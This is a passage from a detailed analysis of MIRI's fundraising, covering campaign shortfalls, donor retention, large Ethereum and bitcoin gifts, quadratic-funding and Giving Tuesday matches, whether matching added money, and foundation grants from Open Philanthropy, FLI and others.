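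For its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI set targets of $500,000 for its main plan and $1.2 million for accelerated growth. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reported a total of $951,817, which MIRI later revised to about $947,000. This was well under half of what it had raised a year earlier. The number of donors barely changed, from 358 to 348, but the largest gifts were gone, and holders of cryptocurrency provided only about 6% of the money. Matching of various kinds made up about 37% of the total, so supporters themselves gave closer to $600,000.

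The 2019 result was worse and is harder to interpret. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports $601,120 raised against a single goal of $1 million. No gift exceeded $100,000, and only two exceeded $50,000. The donor count fell by about a quarter, to 259, but MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person, and there were significantly more of them than in earlier years. MIRI thought new privacy laws in Europe and California were a plausible reason for the increase. Some of the missing donors may therefore have given anonymously, and the true change in donor numbers could be anywhere from a sharp fall to almost none.

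One of the possible reasons MIRI listed for the shortfall applies to every campaign in the table. MIRI observed that between one and four large donors strongly affect the total each year, and that a fair number of them give only once or occasionally. Such donors had pushed several campaigns above expectations. A year without them was bound to come eventually, whatever other supporters thought of MIRI's work.

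### The people who came back

MIRI's yearly records show its steadier support better than its campaign totals do. The number of distinct funders rose 16%, from 491 in 2015 to 571 in 2016. MIRI retained 45% of its 2015 funders the following year, which it described as normal for American charities. Measured in dollars, however, it retained 89%, compared with an average of 46% across a large sample of such charities.

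Those percentages allow a rough estimate of how much each group gave. About 220 of the 571 funders in 2016 had also given in 2015, and they supplied at least $1.4 million of the year's $2.29 million. The other 350 or so, who were either new or returning after a gap, gave at most $875,000, including Open Philanthropy's first grant of $500,000. Excluding that grant, they gave at most about $375,000, or a little over $1,000 each on average.

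Most of MIRI's donors in any year had not given the year before and, if the same rate held, would probably not give the year after. A smaller group of returning donors provided most of the money. MIRI took the 89% as a sign that these donors were unusually committed. That is fair, but a dollar figure depends heavily on a few of the largest donors, and losing one or two could have changed it considerably. MIRI had lost one such donor, Peter Thiel, the year before.

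About a fifth of the money came from outside the United States. Growth abroad came from individuals, especially in Scandinavia, Britain, Australia and Canada, while growth in the United States came mainly from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's base of individual donors was still growing in 2016, but less in the United States than the rise in income suggests.

The largest individual gift that MIRI reported for 2016 was $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a private donor. This is almost certainly the unnamed $300,000 donation that MIRI mentioned when it opened the autumn campaign. If so, it arrived before the campaign and was not counted in its total. The gift was half as large as the combined donations of the campaign's 251 donors. Campaign totals leave out gifts like this, which MIRI's largest supporters could make at any time of year after a private conversation. This is one reason the campaigns are a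 poor guide to how much individuals gave overall.

MIRI's list of top contributors puts Borgeson's lifetime support at $510,492. Apart from two donors known for giving cryptocurrency, four other individuals among its recent supporters have higher totals: Jaan Tallinn ($1,631,447), Loren Merritt ($750,000), Edwin Evans ($639,196) and Richard Schwall ($573,730). These totals cover all years and include matching money that the gifts attracted, so they do not show what each person gave between 2015 and 2019. Some of these relationships have lasted many years. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI thanked Evans, a sponsor since 2010, and Borgeson among about fifty people who had given roughly $5,000 or more.

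These wealthy donors also took care over small sums. In 2018 and 2019, Facebook offered to match donations on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, starting early in the morning US time, until a fixed pool ran out. This took less than twenty seconds each year. MIRI published the names of supporters who had set alarms to claim a share, and Schwall was listed both times.

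## Large gifts of cryptocurrency

One donor gave MIRI more than $1 million in 2017, and another did so in 2018. Each gave over three times as much as Borgeson had in 2016. Both had invested in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. A steep rise in prices had made a small number of early buyers very rich, and a few of them gave part of their gains to MIRI.

### How a price rise becomes a donation

Bitcoin is the oldest cryptocurrency. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, which started in 2015 and where people can also issue their own tokens. In *Building a Secure Future, One Blockchain at a Time*, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee said the technology became mainstream in 2017 partly because prices surged. The prices below are approximate.

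| Date | Bitcoin | Ether | Value of $10,000 of ether bought on 1 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | $1,000 | $8 | $10,000 |
| 30 May 2017 | $2,200 | $210 | $260,000 |
| 31 December 2017 | $14,000 | $750 | $940,000 |
| 31 December 2018 | $3,700 | $130 | $160,000 |

Bitcoin nearly reached $20,000 in mid-December 2017, and ether reached about $1,400 in January 2018. Someone who had put a modest sum into ether a year earlier could give away hundreds of thousands of dollars and still be far richer than before.

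American tax law made it cheaper to give cryptocurrency than to sell it and give the money. A donor who sold ether for $500,000 after buying it for $10,000 more than a year earlier could owe federal tax of up to 23.8% on the $490,000 gain, or about $117,000, leaving $383,000 for the charity. If the donor gave the ether itself, nobody paid tax on the gain, the charity received the full $500,000, and the donor could generally deduct that amount from taxable income, subject to a yearly limit. Someone who bought in the spring of 2017 and gave in December could deduct no more than the purchase price, so the full advantage went to people who had bought before the boom.

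The deduction probably does little to explain MIRI's largest gifts, because it helps only people who pay US tax. MIRI counted its million-dollar donor in 2017 among its international supporters, and its million-dollar donor in 2018 lived in Canada. Vitalik Buterin, who gave the next largest amount, grew up in Canada.

Once the charity has the coins, it bears the risk that their price will fall and decides when to sell. MIRI's accounts record a gift of cryptocurrency at its market value on the day it arrives, and record any later gain or loss separately. When McCaleb gave his XRP in 2013, CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that MIRI would not convert it all immediately.

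In 2017 MIRI seems to have sold sooner. The ether it received in May more than tripled in price by the end of the year, so keeping all of it would have produced a gain of over $2 million. But ProPublica lists only $19,165 in gains from selling assets that year. MIRI's net assets grew by about $730,000 more than its surplus, which suggests that assets it still held rose in value, though some of that increase probably came from ordinary shares.

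Selling early meant missing most of the boom, but it was the safer policy for a charity with salaries to pay. Over 2018, ether lost more than four-fifths of its value and bitcoin almost three-quarters. If MIRI had held the roughly $1.65 million in cryptocurrency from its December 2017 campaign, it would have been worth less than $400,000 a year later.

MIRI has kept at least one holding for longer. At the end of 2025 it still had about 980,000 lumens, the currency of Stellar, another payment network that McCaleb developed. According to MIRI's audited accounts, they were worth $196,000, down from about $327,000 at the start of the year.

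### The gifts of 2017 and 2018

The table lists the large gifts from 2017 on, at their value when MIRI received them or, for the MKR tokens, when it sold them. It leaves out the poker players' matching gift of December 2017, which was $295,899 in bitcoin.

| Date | Giver | Form | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | About $764,000 |
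| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | Bitcoin | $59,251 |
| 2018 | Second anonymous Ethereum investor | Through a Canadian fund | $1.02 million |
| 2021 | Probably the same investor as in 2018 | MKR tokens | $15.6 million |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $4.4 million |
| 2026 | Third anonymous Ethereum investor | Not stated | Probably $2.9 million |

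The first of these gifts arrived on 30 May 2017, when MIRI was not running a campaign. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) called it a surprise. The gift equaled 44% of what MIRI had raised in 2016 and nearly half of what it spent in 2017. At that day's price it was roughly 4,800 ether, which would have been worth about $40,000 at the start of the year.

Buterin invented and co-founded Ethereum. His gift came near the end of the December campaign and was worth about 1,000 ether at that week's prices. He also supported MIRI at other times. His lifetime total on MIRI's list of top contributors is $5,411,216, about $268,000 more than his gifts of December 2017 and May 2021 combined. The difference includes any matching money his donations attracted.

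Less is known about the two bitcoin donors. Calderon's lifetime total on the same list is within a dollar of his 2017 gift, so he does not appear to have given before or since. Van Voorden's total, marked "via Bitcoin", is $71,461, so he gave about $12,000 on other occasions.

MIRI called the 2018 donor "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". The $1.02 million came through a fund that Rethink Charity Forward had recently set up for MIRI's Canadian supporters. It was MIRI's largest single donation from an individual up to that point. The fund most likely sold the cryptocurrency and passed on dollars, since Siviq's copy of the 2018 return lists only $208,943 in total non-cash gifts. MIRI evidently still counted the gift as cryptocurrency, because its cryptocurrency total for the year would otherwise be much smaller.

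MIRI's review gives the year of the gift but not the month. Ether was near its peak in January 2018 and had lost most of its value by December, so the donor may have given either when their holdings were worth the most or after the price had fallen.

MIRI's announcements don't include reasons for giving from any of these donors, named or anonymous. High cryptocurrency prices explain how they could afford such gifts but not why they chose MIRI, since thousands of other investors profited from the same boom and gave it nothing.

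### What MIRI would have raised without cryptocurrency

MIRI published the share of its income that came in cryptocurrency for both years and both campaigns. The dollar amounts follow from those shares.

| Period | Total raised | Share in cryptocurrency | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2017 | $5.85 million | 42% | $2.46 million |
| December 2017 campaign | $2.50 million | 66% | $1.65 million |
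| All of 2018 | $5.1 million | 23% | $1.17 million |
| 2018 campaign | $0.95 million | 6% | $0.06 million |

Excluding all cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million in 2017. MIRI pointed out that this was 1.5 times what it had raised in 2016, and that gifts of every size had grown. It presented 2017 as an outlier on top of a rising trend.

The campaign's $1.65 million and the $1.01 million from May add up to $2.66 million, which is 46% of 2017 contributions instead of 42%. MIRI did not explain the difference. Subtracting the $2.66 million leaves $3.2 million, or 1.4 times the 2016 total. This comparison may slightly understate the growth, because it excludes cryptocurrency from 2017 but includes any that MIRI received in 2016.

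Most of that growth came from two institutions. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in 2017, up from $500,000 the year before. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new charity supporting work on threats to humanity's survival, gave $200,000. Excluding cryptocurrency and these grants, MIRI received between $1.74 million and $1.94 million in 2017, compared with $1.79 million in 2016 excluding Open Philanthropy's grant. Other donors of ordinary money therefore gave about the same total in both years.

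Their support may still have been growing. MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017, at least 30% more than in 2016. Regular supporters who owned bitcoin had good reason to give it that December instead of dollars, and those who did so lowered the total given in dollars without giving any less.

Without the boom, MIRI would have raised somewhere between $3.4 million and the actual total of $5.85 million, probably much nearer the lower figure. The lower figure assumes that nobody who gave cryptocurrency would have given anything otherwise, and the higher one that they would all have given the same amounts in dollars. The named donors and the poker players supplied over 90% of the cryptocurrency, mostly in amounts that few people could give without a windfall. The May donor's ether had risen about 26-fold in value in five months. Buterin and van Voorden gave at other times too, so they might well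 have given something in 2017, but probably much less. The smaller donors, who gave about $165,000 in cryptocurrency during the December campaign, are the most likely to have given dollars instead.

MIRI's percentages may understate how much of its funding came from cryptocurrency wealth. They count only gifts made in cryptocurrency, so an investor who sold bitcoin and donated the proceeds would normally count as an ordinary donor. Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, appears on MIRI's list of past contributors with a total of $132,226, but the list does not show how it paid. In 2020 MIRI announced a grant that Open Philanthropy made in partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership.

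The same calculation for 2018 leaves about $3.9 million, about 16% more than MIRI's figure for 2017. So by MIRI's count, income in other forms kept growing in 2018, and cryptocurrency gifts fell by more than total contributions did.

Cryptocurrency brought in between $3.6 million and $3.8 million across the two years. Had MIRI spent the same amounts without it, its net assets at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.9 million instead of $8.6 million. That would have covered about eight months of spending at its 2020 rate, compared with the 13 months it actually had. MIRI could have stayed open without the cryptocurrency, but it wanted enough for at least 15 months, so it would probably have hired fewer people or hired them later.

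### The boom of 2021 and after

In 2021, as cryptocurrency prices reached new highs, MIRI received its two largest cryptocurrency gifts up to then. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced both on 13 May. An anonymous investor had given 3,001 MKR, the voting token of MakerDAO, which runs a dollar-linked currency on Ethereum. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, more than twice what it had spent in 2020.

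The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. This gift accounts for nearly all the restricted money that MIRI held at the end of 2024.

The tokens appear to have lost about 3% of their value between MIRI receiving and selling them. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists a time-restricted balance of $6,085,297 at the end of 2024, after four yearly releases of $2.5 million. Adding those releases back implies that MIRI recorded the gift at about $16.09 million, some $490,000 more than the sale brought in. Its tax return for 2021 lists a nearly equal loss of $495,133 on sales of assets.

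MIRI has given two accounts of who this donor was. In its announcement, it identified the investor as the one who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. Its transparency page, both in a copy from November 2024 and in the current version, lists one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave "in 2018 and 2021" and "a different" one who gave in 2017. The later account is more likely to be correct, because MIRI drew the distinction explicitly and has kept it, and a gift of $1.01 million is easy to confuse with one of $1.02 million. If so, the Canadian donor of 2018 gave about 15 times as much in 2021, and the donor of May 2017 did not make another gift on that scale.

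The day before the announcement, Buterin had made another surprise gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He had given about the same amount of ether in December 2017, but the new gift was worth nearly six times as much in dollars, almost entirely because the price of ether had risen.

MIRI was a minor recipient of Buterin's giving that month. According to *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, he also gave tokens with a nominal value of $1 billion to a Covid relief fund in India and $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-ageing charity. Much of this was in newer currencies whose prices fell sharply as the news spread, so the charities could not count on receiving those sums.

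*Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, includes Buterin's later explanation that in 2021 he received a large quantity of tokens such as SHIB, worth more than $1 billion at their peak. He said he quickly converted some of them into ether for relatively "normal" institutions and gave half of the remaining SHIB to the Future of Life Institute. MIRI's ether may have come from that sale. If so, Buterin made the gift as much to dispose of a sudden fortune as because of any new judgement of MIRI's research.

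*How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* quotes Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who was unsure whether he and others could claim credit for influencing Buterin, though "we might well have had some influence". Another contributor shared his doubt about cause and effect. Buterin had already given MIRI more than $1 million before their efforts in 2021, so those efforts cannot have first drawn him to it.

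The two gifts made up more than three-quarters of MIRI's $25.8 million in contributions in 2021. Without them, it would have received about $5.3 million, less than the $7.6 million it received in 2020. The large gifts then stopped for several years. Buterin's lifetime total was the same in April 2026 as in MIRI's November 2021 list, and MIRI received only about $10,000 in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $119,000 in 2025. When its December 2025 campaign fell short of its goal, MIRI said that donors with ties to cryptocurrency had given substantially in boom years, and that falling prices that autumn might have reduced their support.

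The next large gift from an Ethereum investor nevertheless came soon after that fall in prices. MIRI's transparency page lists another anonymous Ethereum investor, "different" from the earlier ones, who gave in 2026. The page appears to list donors by the size of their gifts and places this one between Buterin and Tallinn, which implies a total between $1.6 million and $5.4 million. In January 2026, an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to help complete the campaign. That amount fits the range, but MIRI has not confirmed that the two donors are the same person. Early investors in ether could still have gains large enough for such a gift after a few months of falling prices.

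## Matching schemes and tax-deductible routes for donors

MIRI reported that its income from matching rose almost fivefold in 2017 and slightly more in 2018. Some sponsors were wealthy people who had chosen to support MIRI. Others were employers, Facebook and a cryptocurrency company, which would have given the same money to other charities if their supporters had claimed it first.

Four kinds of matching contributed to the 2018 campaign:

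| Scheme | Matching money for MIRI | What supporters had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Double Up Drive | $229,000 | Give to a listed charity before the pool ran out |
| Employers | over $62,000 | Claim a match from their own company |
| Facebook's Giving Tuesday | $40,072 | Give within about 16 seconds of the start |
| WeTrust Spring | about $15,000 | Give ether, preferably in many separate gifts |

The WeTrust figure is an estimate. MIRI received just over $31,000 in ether from that scheme, but this apparently includes its supporters' own gifts, worth about $16,000 at the late November price of roughly $110 per ether. With this estimate, the four lines add up to about $346,000, close to the 37% of the campaign total that MIRI attributed to matching.

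### The poker players

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) started at the 2014 World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. According to Wikipedia's *Raising for Effective Giving*, the poker players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem founded it with the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Berlin charity. Its members, mostly professional poker players and financial investors, pledge a percentage of their income to charities REG selects. REG recommended MIRI as one of these charities.

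Poker winnings arrive irregularly and in large sums. In 2017, for example, Boeree and Kurganov won a team tournament and gave away half of the $273,964 prize. REG had raised just over $1 million that year before its December matching challenge ended, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* (2017). Some donors thought giving to REG was a better use of their money than giving to the charities it supported. Aceso Under Glass' *2015 donations* (2015) reports a $5,000 gift to REG, made despite the blogger's scepticism of charities that raise money for other charities, because REG had such a specific mission.

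REG was already a modest source of income for MIRI before the large matches. MIRI reported receiving $93,548 through REG in 2016, or close to $150,000 including gifts made through REG's parent foundation, many of them on REG's advice. In 2018 the online poker company PokerStars gave $115,000 through REG, separately from any match.

The players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley sponsored the December 2017 match for MIRI and other charities. MIRI's supporters reached its $300,000 matching cap within two weeks. The whole challenge raised $4.5 million, including the sponsors' money, in less than three weeks. GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity, received $588,000 in donations, so the challenge appealed well beyond people worried about AI.

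Smith and other players ran a larger version in 2018, the Double Up Drive. It opened on 27 November with $940,000 for eight charities working on near-term problems and $200,000, backed by the player Aaron Merchak, for MIRI and REG. An anonymous sponsor added $150,000 to the near-term pool, and Tom Crowley gave $1.127 million, half his winnings from a fantasy sports championship, which brought the total to $2.417 million. Donors used up the matching funds a day early, and Martin Crowley matched everything given on the last day, taking the sponsors' total above $2.7 million. MIRI received $229,000, more than the $200,000 first set aside for it and REG together.

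### WeTrust and the quadratic formula

WeTrust Spring, a website for donating cryptocurrency, ran a match for 18 charities in the week before 27 November 2018. MIRI called it the first use of a method proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) and now usually called quadratic funding. Buterin advised WeTrust and was already a major donor to MIRI. There is no evidence that this affected the result, which depended on the gifts.

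The method is meant to correct for free riding. When a project benefits many people, each of them counts only their own benefit in deciding what to give, so together they give too little, and the shortfall grows with the size of the group. Quadratic funding therefore adds more money when more people contribute. A project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

ideal total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

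Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. The subsidy is the ideal total minus the sum of the gifts. A single gift earns no subsidy, because squaring its square root returns the same amount. Two gifts of 5 ether have an ideal total of 20, so the subsidy is 10. Gifts of 1 and 9 ether also add up to 10, but their ideal total is (1 + 3)² = 16, so the subsidy is only 6.

If n equal gifts add up to T, each gift is T/n, and the sum of their square roots is n × √(T/n) = √(nT). The ideal total is therefore nT, and the subsidy is (n − 1) × T. WeTrust published the number and total of the gifts to the two leading charities, though not the size of each gift. Treating each charity's gifts as equal gives the following results, in ether:

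| | MIRI | Lupus Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gifts | 64 | 22 |
| Total given | 147.751 | 23.851 |
| Ideal total | 9,456 | 525 |
| Subsidy before scaling | 9,308 | 501 |
| Share of the two subsidies | 94.9% | 5.1% |

No sponsor could pay more than 9,000 ether in subsidies on 148 ether of gifts, so the sponsor scales every subsidy down by the same fraction until the total fits the pool. MIRI received more than 91% of the pool. The equal-gift calculation gives 91% only if the subsidies of the other 16 charities added up to about 420 ether before scaling, less than the Lupus Foundation's alone. This is plausible if most of them had only a handful of donors.

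The calculation agrees with the result, but this is weak evidence that WeTrust used this formula. The gifts to MIRI were surely not all the same size, and unequal gifts would have reduced its subsidy by an unknown amount. MIRI would also have done very well under simpler rules. An ordinary match in proportion to the money given would have awarded it 86% of what the two leaders received.

The exact variant WeTrust used is unclear. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* described a 100% match of each person's ether, up to $100,000, which sounds like an ordinary one-to-one match. But MIRI reported that the number of separate donors strongly affected the match, and that some supporters "went deep" into working out which variant it was because they wanted to know how large donations could produce a 450% match on the minimum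 gift of 0.1 ether.

The general formula explains why small gifts did so well. If MIRI already had the 64 equal gifts in the table, another gift of 0.1 ether would raise its ideal total before scaling by about 62 ether, and one of 10 ether would raise it by about 625. The larger gift is a hundred times the size but adds only about ten times as much. Large gifts from other people also increase the subsidy on each small gift, because the formula multiplies the square roots of the large and small gifts together.

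The formula has several versions for a limited budget. In the one Buterin and colleagues proposed, each project keeps its gifts and receives a fixed fraction of its ideal subsidy. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) analyses another, in which the organiser keeps the donors' gifts for a later round and the projects divide only the sponsor's pool, in proportion to their ideal totals. With the equal gifts above, MIRI would have received 94.7% of the two leaders' combined money under Pasquini's rule and 94.9% under Buterin and colleagues', so the choice between them would hardly have mattered to MIRI.

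WeTrust may have contributed one ether for every ether donated across all 18 charities, then divided that pool among them using a quadratic rule. This is only a guess, but it would reconcile the advertised 100% match with the weight given to the number of donors, and it roughly fits the $31,000 MIRI received.

### Facebook and employers

Facebook's match on Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, favoured donors who gave quickly. In 2018 Facebook and PayPal offered to match donations to almost any registered US charity dollar for dollar, starting at 5 a.m. Pacific time, up to a total of $7 million. They limited the match to $250,000 per charity and $20,000 per donor. Each donation was capped at $2,500, so a donor had to make eight in a row to have the full $20,000 matched. Kaufman (2018), in *Facebook Donation Match*, advised effective altruists to practise beforehand and found that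 he could make eight donations in about eight seconds.

In 2017, a $2 million matching pool lasted 86 seconds. According to MIRI, the $7 million pool in 2018 ran out in the sixteenth second. By then, 11 donors had made 20 donations to MIRI worth $40,072, about two-thirds of the $61,023 it received on Facebook that day. MIRI reported that another $7 million ran out within 14 seconds in 2019, and that its supporters secured $45,915 in matching money on donations of $77,325. The donations and the match together made up a fifth of that year's campaign total.

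A group of volunteers helped MIRI's supporters with Giving Tuesday 2018, after about two months of preparation. They collected pledges, studied card limits and published instructions and videos. In *EA Giving Tuesday Donation Matching Initiative 2018 Retrospective*, Norowitz (2019) estimated that the organisers had worked 330 hours. Donors using the volunteers' fundraising pages gave $719,000 to various charities and secured $469,000 in matching money. In 2017, when the volunteers had less than a week to prepare, donors gave $379,000 and secured $48,000.

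Employer matching required much less effort and brought MIRI more money. Many American companies match their employees' donations to any registered charity, up to a yearly limit. MIRI received over $180,000 through such programmes in 2016, about 8% of its contributions and its highest matching total up to then. In December 2017, MIRI attributed more than $100,000 to donors who used these programmes. The amount fell slightly in 2018. MIRI was well placed to benefit because many of its donors were well-paid technology workers, and their employers did not need to have any opinion of its research.

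### Tax relief for donors abroad

American donors can deduct gifts to MIRI from their taxable income, but many countries give tax relief only for gifts to charities registered at home. For a donor who pays tax at 40%, a deductible gift of $1,000 costs $600, so someone willing to spend $1,000 can give about $1,670. The usual solution for donors in those countries is to give to a local charity, which then makes a grant to the American one.

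MIRI began looking for such arrangements in late 2016, and Colm Ó Riain, its fundraising specialist, set many of them up. By 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation offered a tax-deductible route for residents of several European countries, including Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. In Canada, Rethink Charity, an effective altruist organisation, ran a fund called RC Forward.

Most of the money that first passed through the Canadian route came from one donor. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) reported that the fund had recently processed a gift to MIRI of 1.35 million Canadian dollars, out of roughly 2 million it had passed on to all charities. *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018) put the gift at 1.33 million. This was the $1.02 million from the second anonymous Ethereum investor. The June briefing shows that it arrived in the first half of 2018, when ether was still worth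 several times its December price.

The share of MIRI's contributions from outside the United States rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017. MIRI attributed most of the increase to the $1.01 million ether gift of May 2017, and said the share would still have risen to 25% without it. MIRI seems to have subtracted the gift from the foreign contributions but not from the total. Subtracting it from both gives about 30%.

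Neither figure shows that tax relief caused the growth. Excluding the May gift, foreign contributions rose from roughly $460,000 to $1.45 million. MIRI did not specify whether it counted Buterin as a foreign donor. If it did, his December gift made up more than half of the $1.45 million, and also excluding it would put the foreign share at about 17%, lower than in 2016. MIRI expected its new arrangements to raise the share substantially in 2018. The Canadian gift alone supplied a fifth of that year's contributions, but its donor might have given without a tax benefit.

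### Whether the matches added money

A match adds money only if the sponsor would otherwise have given less. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a foundation that intends to fill a charity's $5 million funding gap. The foundation offers to match the first $2.5 million from the public and plans to make up any shortfall afterwards. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation matches it and later adds $3 million. The charity ends up with $5 million whether the public gives nothing or $2.5 million, although every donor was told their gift would be doubled.

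Kaufman wrote in *Participating in Donation Matching* (2016) that sponsors who match donations to particular charities would almost always give the same amount anyway. But in a small informal survey, *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching*, a strong majority of respondents believed that the sponsor's money depended entirely on donors' gifts.

MIRI's history supports Kaufman's view of sponsors who choose a charity themselves. When MIRI dropped matching in 2015, its usual sponsors gave directly instead. The 2017 challenge is less clear, because the poker players might have sent the $300,000 to another charity if MIRI's supporters had not claimed it. But those supporters had given about $430,000 in December 2016 without a match, so they were very likely to reach the cap anyway. They gave about $2.2 million in the month of the challenge, so hardly any individual donor could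 have changed what the players paid.

The evidence on the Double Up Drive is mixed. *Should EAs participate in the Double Up Drive*, a discussion on the same forum, concluded that gifts seemed to attract extra money from the sponsors once the total passed $2.4 million, but that nobody outside knew whether they had done so before then. The sponsors gave only about $300,000 after that point, across all the charities. Even if the sponsors had already decided how much to give, donors may have influenced how the sponsors divided the money, which would still have benefited MIRI.

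Facebook and employers matched gifts to almost any charity. If MIRI's supporters had not donated on Giving Tuesday, Facebook's $40,072 would have gone to other charities. MIRI's share of WeTrust's pool would likewise have gone to others among the 18 participating charities. These three sources supplied about $117,000, a third of the matching money in MIRI's 2018 campaign and a little over 2% of its income for the year. Of all the matching money, MIRI most clearly would not have received this portion otherwise.

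Matching on Giving Tuesday seems to have had only a small effect on how much of their own money supporters gave. Norowitz's group asked its donors how much they would not have given in 2018 or 2019 without the match, and the answers came to 12% of the total. He considered this figure highly uncertain.

These schemes tested how well a charity's supporters could organise. Kaufman described Facebook's pool as money distributed roughly in proportion to "how organized and coordinated their donors are", and encouraged effective altruists to take advantage of it. Quadratic funding is vulnerable to this kind of coordination because it assumes that donors decide separately, so that many small gifts indicate a widely shared benefit. One person who gives 100 ether attracts no subsidy, but if ten friends agree to give 10 ether each, the ideal subsidy is 900 ether, even if only one of them cares about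 the project.

Buterin and colleagues recognised that donors could exploit the matching formula. In their example, the sponsor pays a tenth of the ideal subsidy, and one person posing as 20 donors gets back about twice what they put in. Identity checks can prevent this, but they cannot stop real people from coordinating, which Buterin and colleagues called perhaps the greatest challenge for the method. Later organisers changed the formula, and Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes a round that reduced the match for causes whose donors mostly supported the same things. MIRI's 64 gifts were legitimate under WeTrust's rules, but a close-knit group of supporters would probably have attracted a smaller match under Giveth's.

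The matches seem to have attracted donations mainly from people MIRI had already persuaded. In 2018, its matching income was slightly higher than in 2017, but the number of new donors fell by 27% while the number of returning donors continued to grow.

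## Grants from foundations and pooled funds

Grants brought MIRI far more money than the matching schemes did, and a handful of people made the decisions about them. Four institutions made most of the grants between 2015 and 2019. Three got most of their money from one very rich person or couple: Elon Musk at the Future of Life Institute, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna at Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The fourth, the Long-Term Future Fund, pooled gifts from many effective altruists. Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy officer who also managed this fund until 2018, had a leading part in three of the grants below.

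| Awarded | Funder | Amount | Terms | Who decided or investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | Three years, for agent foundations | Review panel |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | General support | Beckstead and two colleagues |
| September and December 2017 | BERI | $100,000 each | – | BERI |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | General support over three years | Beckstead |
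| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $150,000 | Restricted to retraining | Claire Zabel |
| August 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $488,994 | Unrestricted, with a suggested use | Beckstead alone |
| November 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $40,000 | – | New team of managers |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | General support over two years | Committee |
| Early 2019 | BERI | $600,000 | – | BERI |
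| Spring 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Unrestricted | Team of managers |

### Musk's money and an open competition

MIRI won the first of these grants in a competition open to researchers anywhere. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for $6 million of the $10 million that Musk had given it, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications, concluded that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. A review panel decided the awards in late June 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winners, including a project led by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI.

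Fallenstein proposed to build toy models of the problems that very capable machines would pose, and to look for their mathematical foundations. One aim was a better model of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The summary compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build a rocket that reached space.

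The grant's terms were tighter than those of most later grants. MIRI could spend the money only on the project it had proposed, and overhead could not exceed 15%. Musk had also required the Future of Life Institute to pay out his $6 million evenly over three years, which made it hard to support shorter projects until Open Philanthropy contributed. MIRI's grant ran for three years, which fitted Musk's condition, so his money probably paid for it.

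Bourgon reported that MIRI received $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, about a tenth of that year's contributions. Besides its main grant, which was for agent foundations, MIRI administered two smaller awards, $49,310 for AI Impacts and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar, who was studying self-reference in theorem-proving software. The first year's third of the main grant plus both smaller awards comes to $169,393, close to the reported total, so the smaller awards seem to have been paid almost entirely in that year. If so, the institute's funding for agent foundations made up only about 5% of MIRI's 2015 contributions.

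This was the only grant in the table for which MIRI competed directly with university researchers, and only about one applicant in eight succeeded. The panel also supported work on autonomous weapons, economics and law, and Open Philanthropy thought it too early to know which directions would matter. The award is fair evidence that the panel found Fallenstein's proposal worth trying, but not much evidence of how the panel ranked agent foundations against other safety research.

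### Open Philanthropy's first two grants

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists the whole 2017 grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* and the whole 2019 grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

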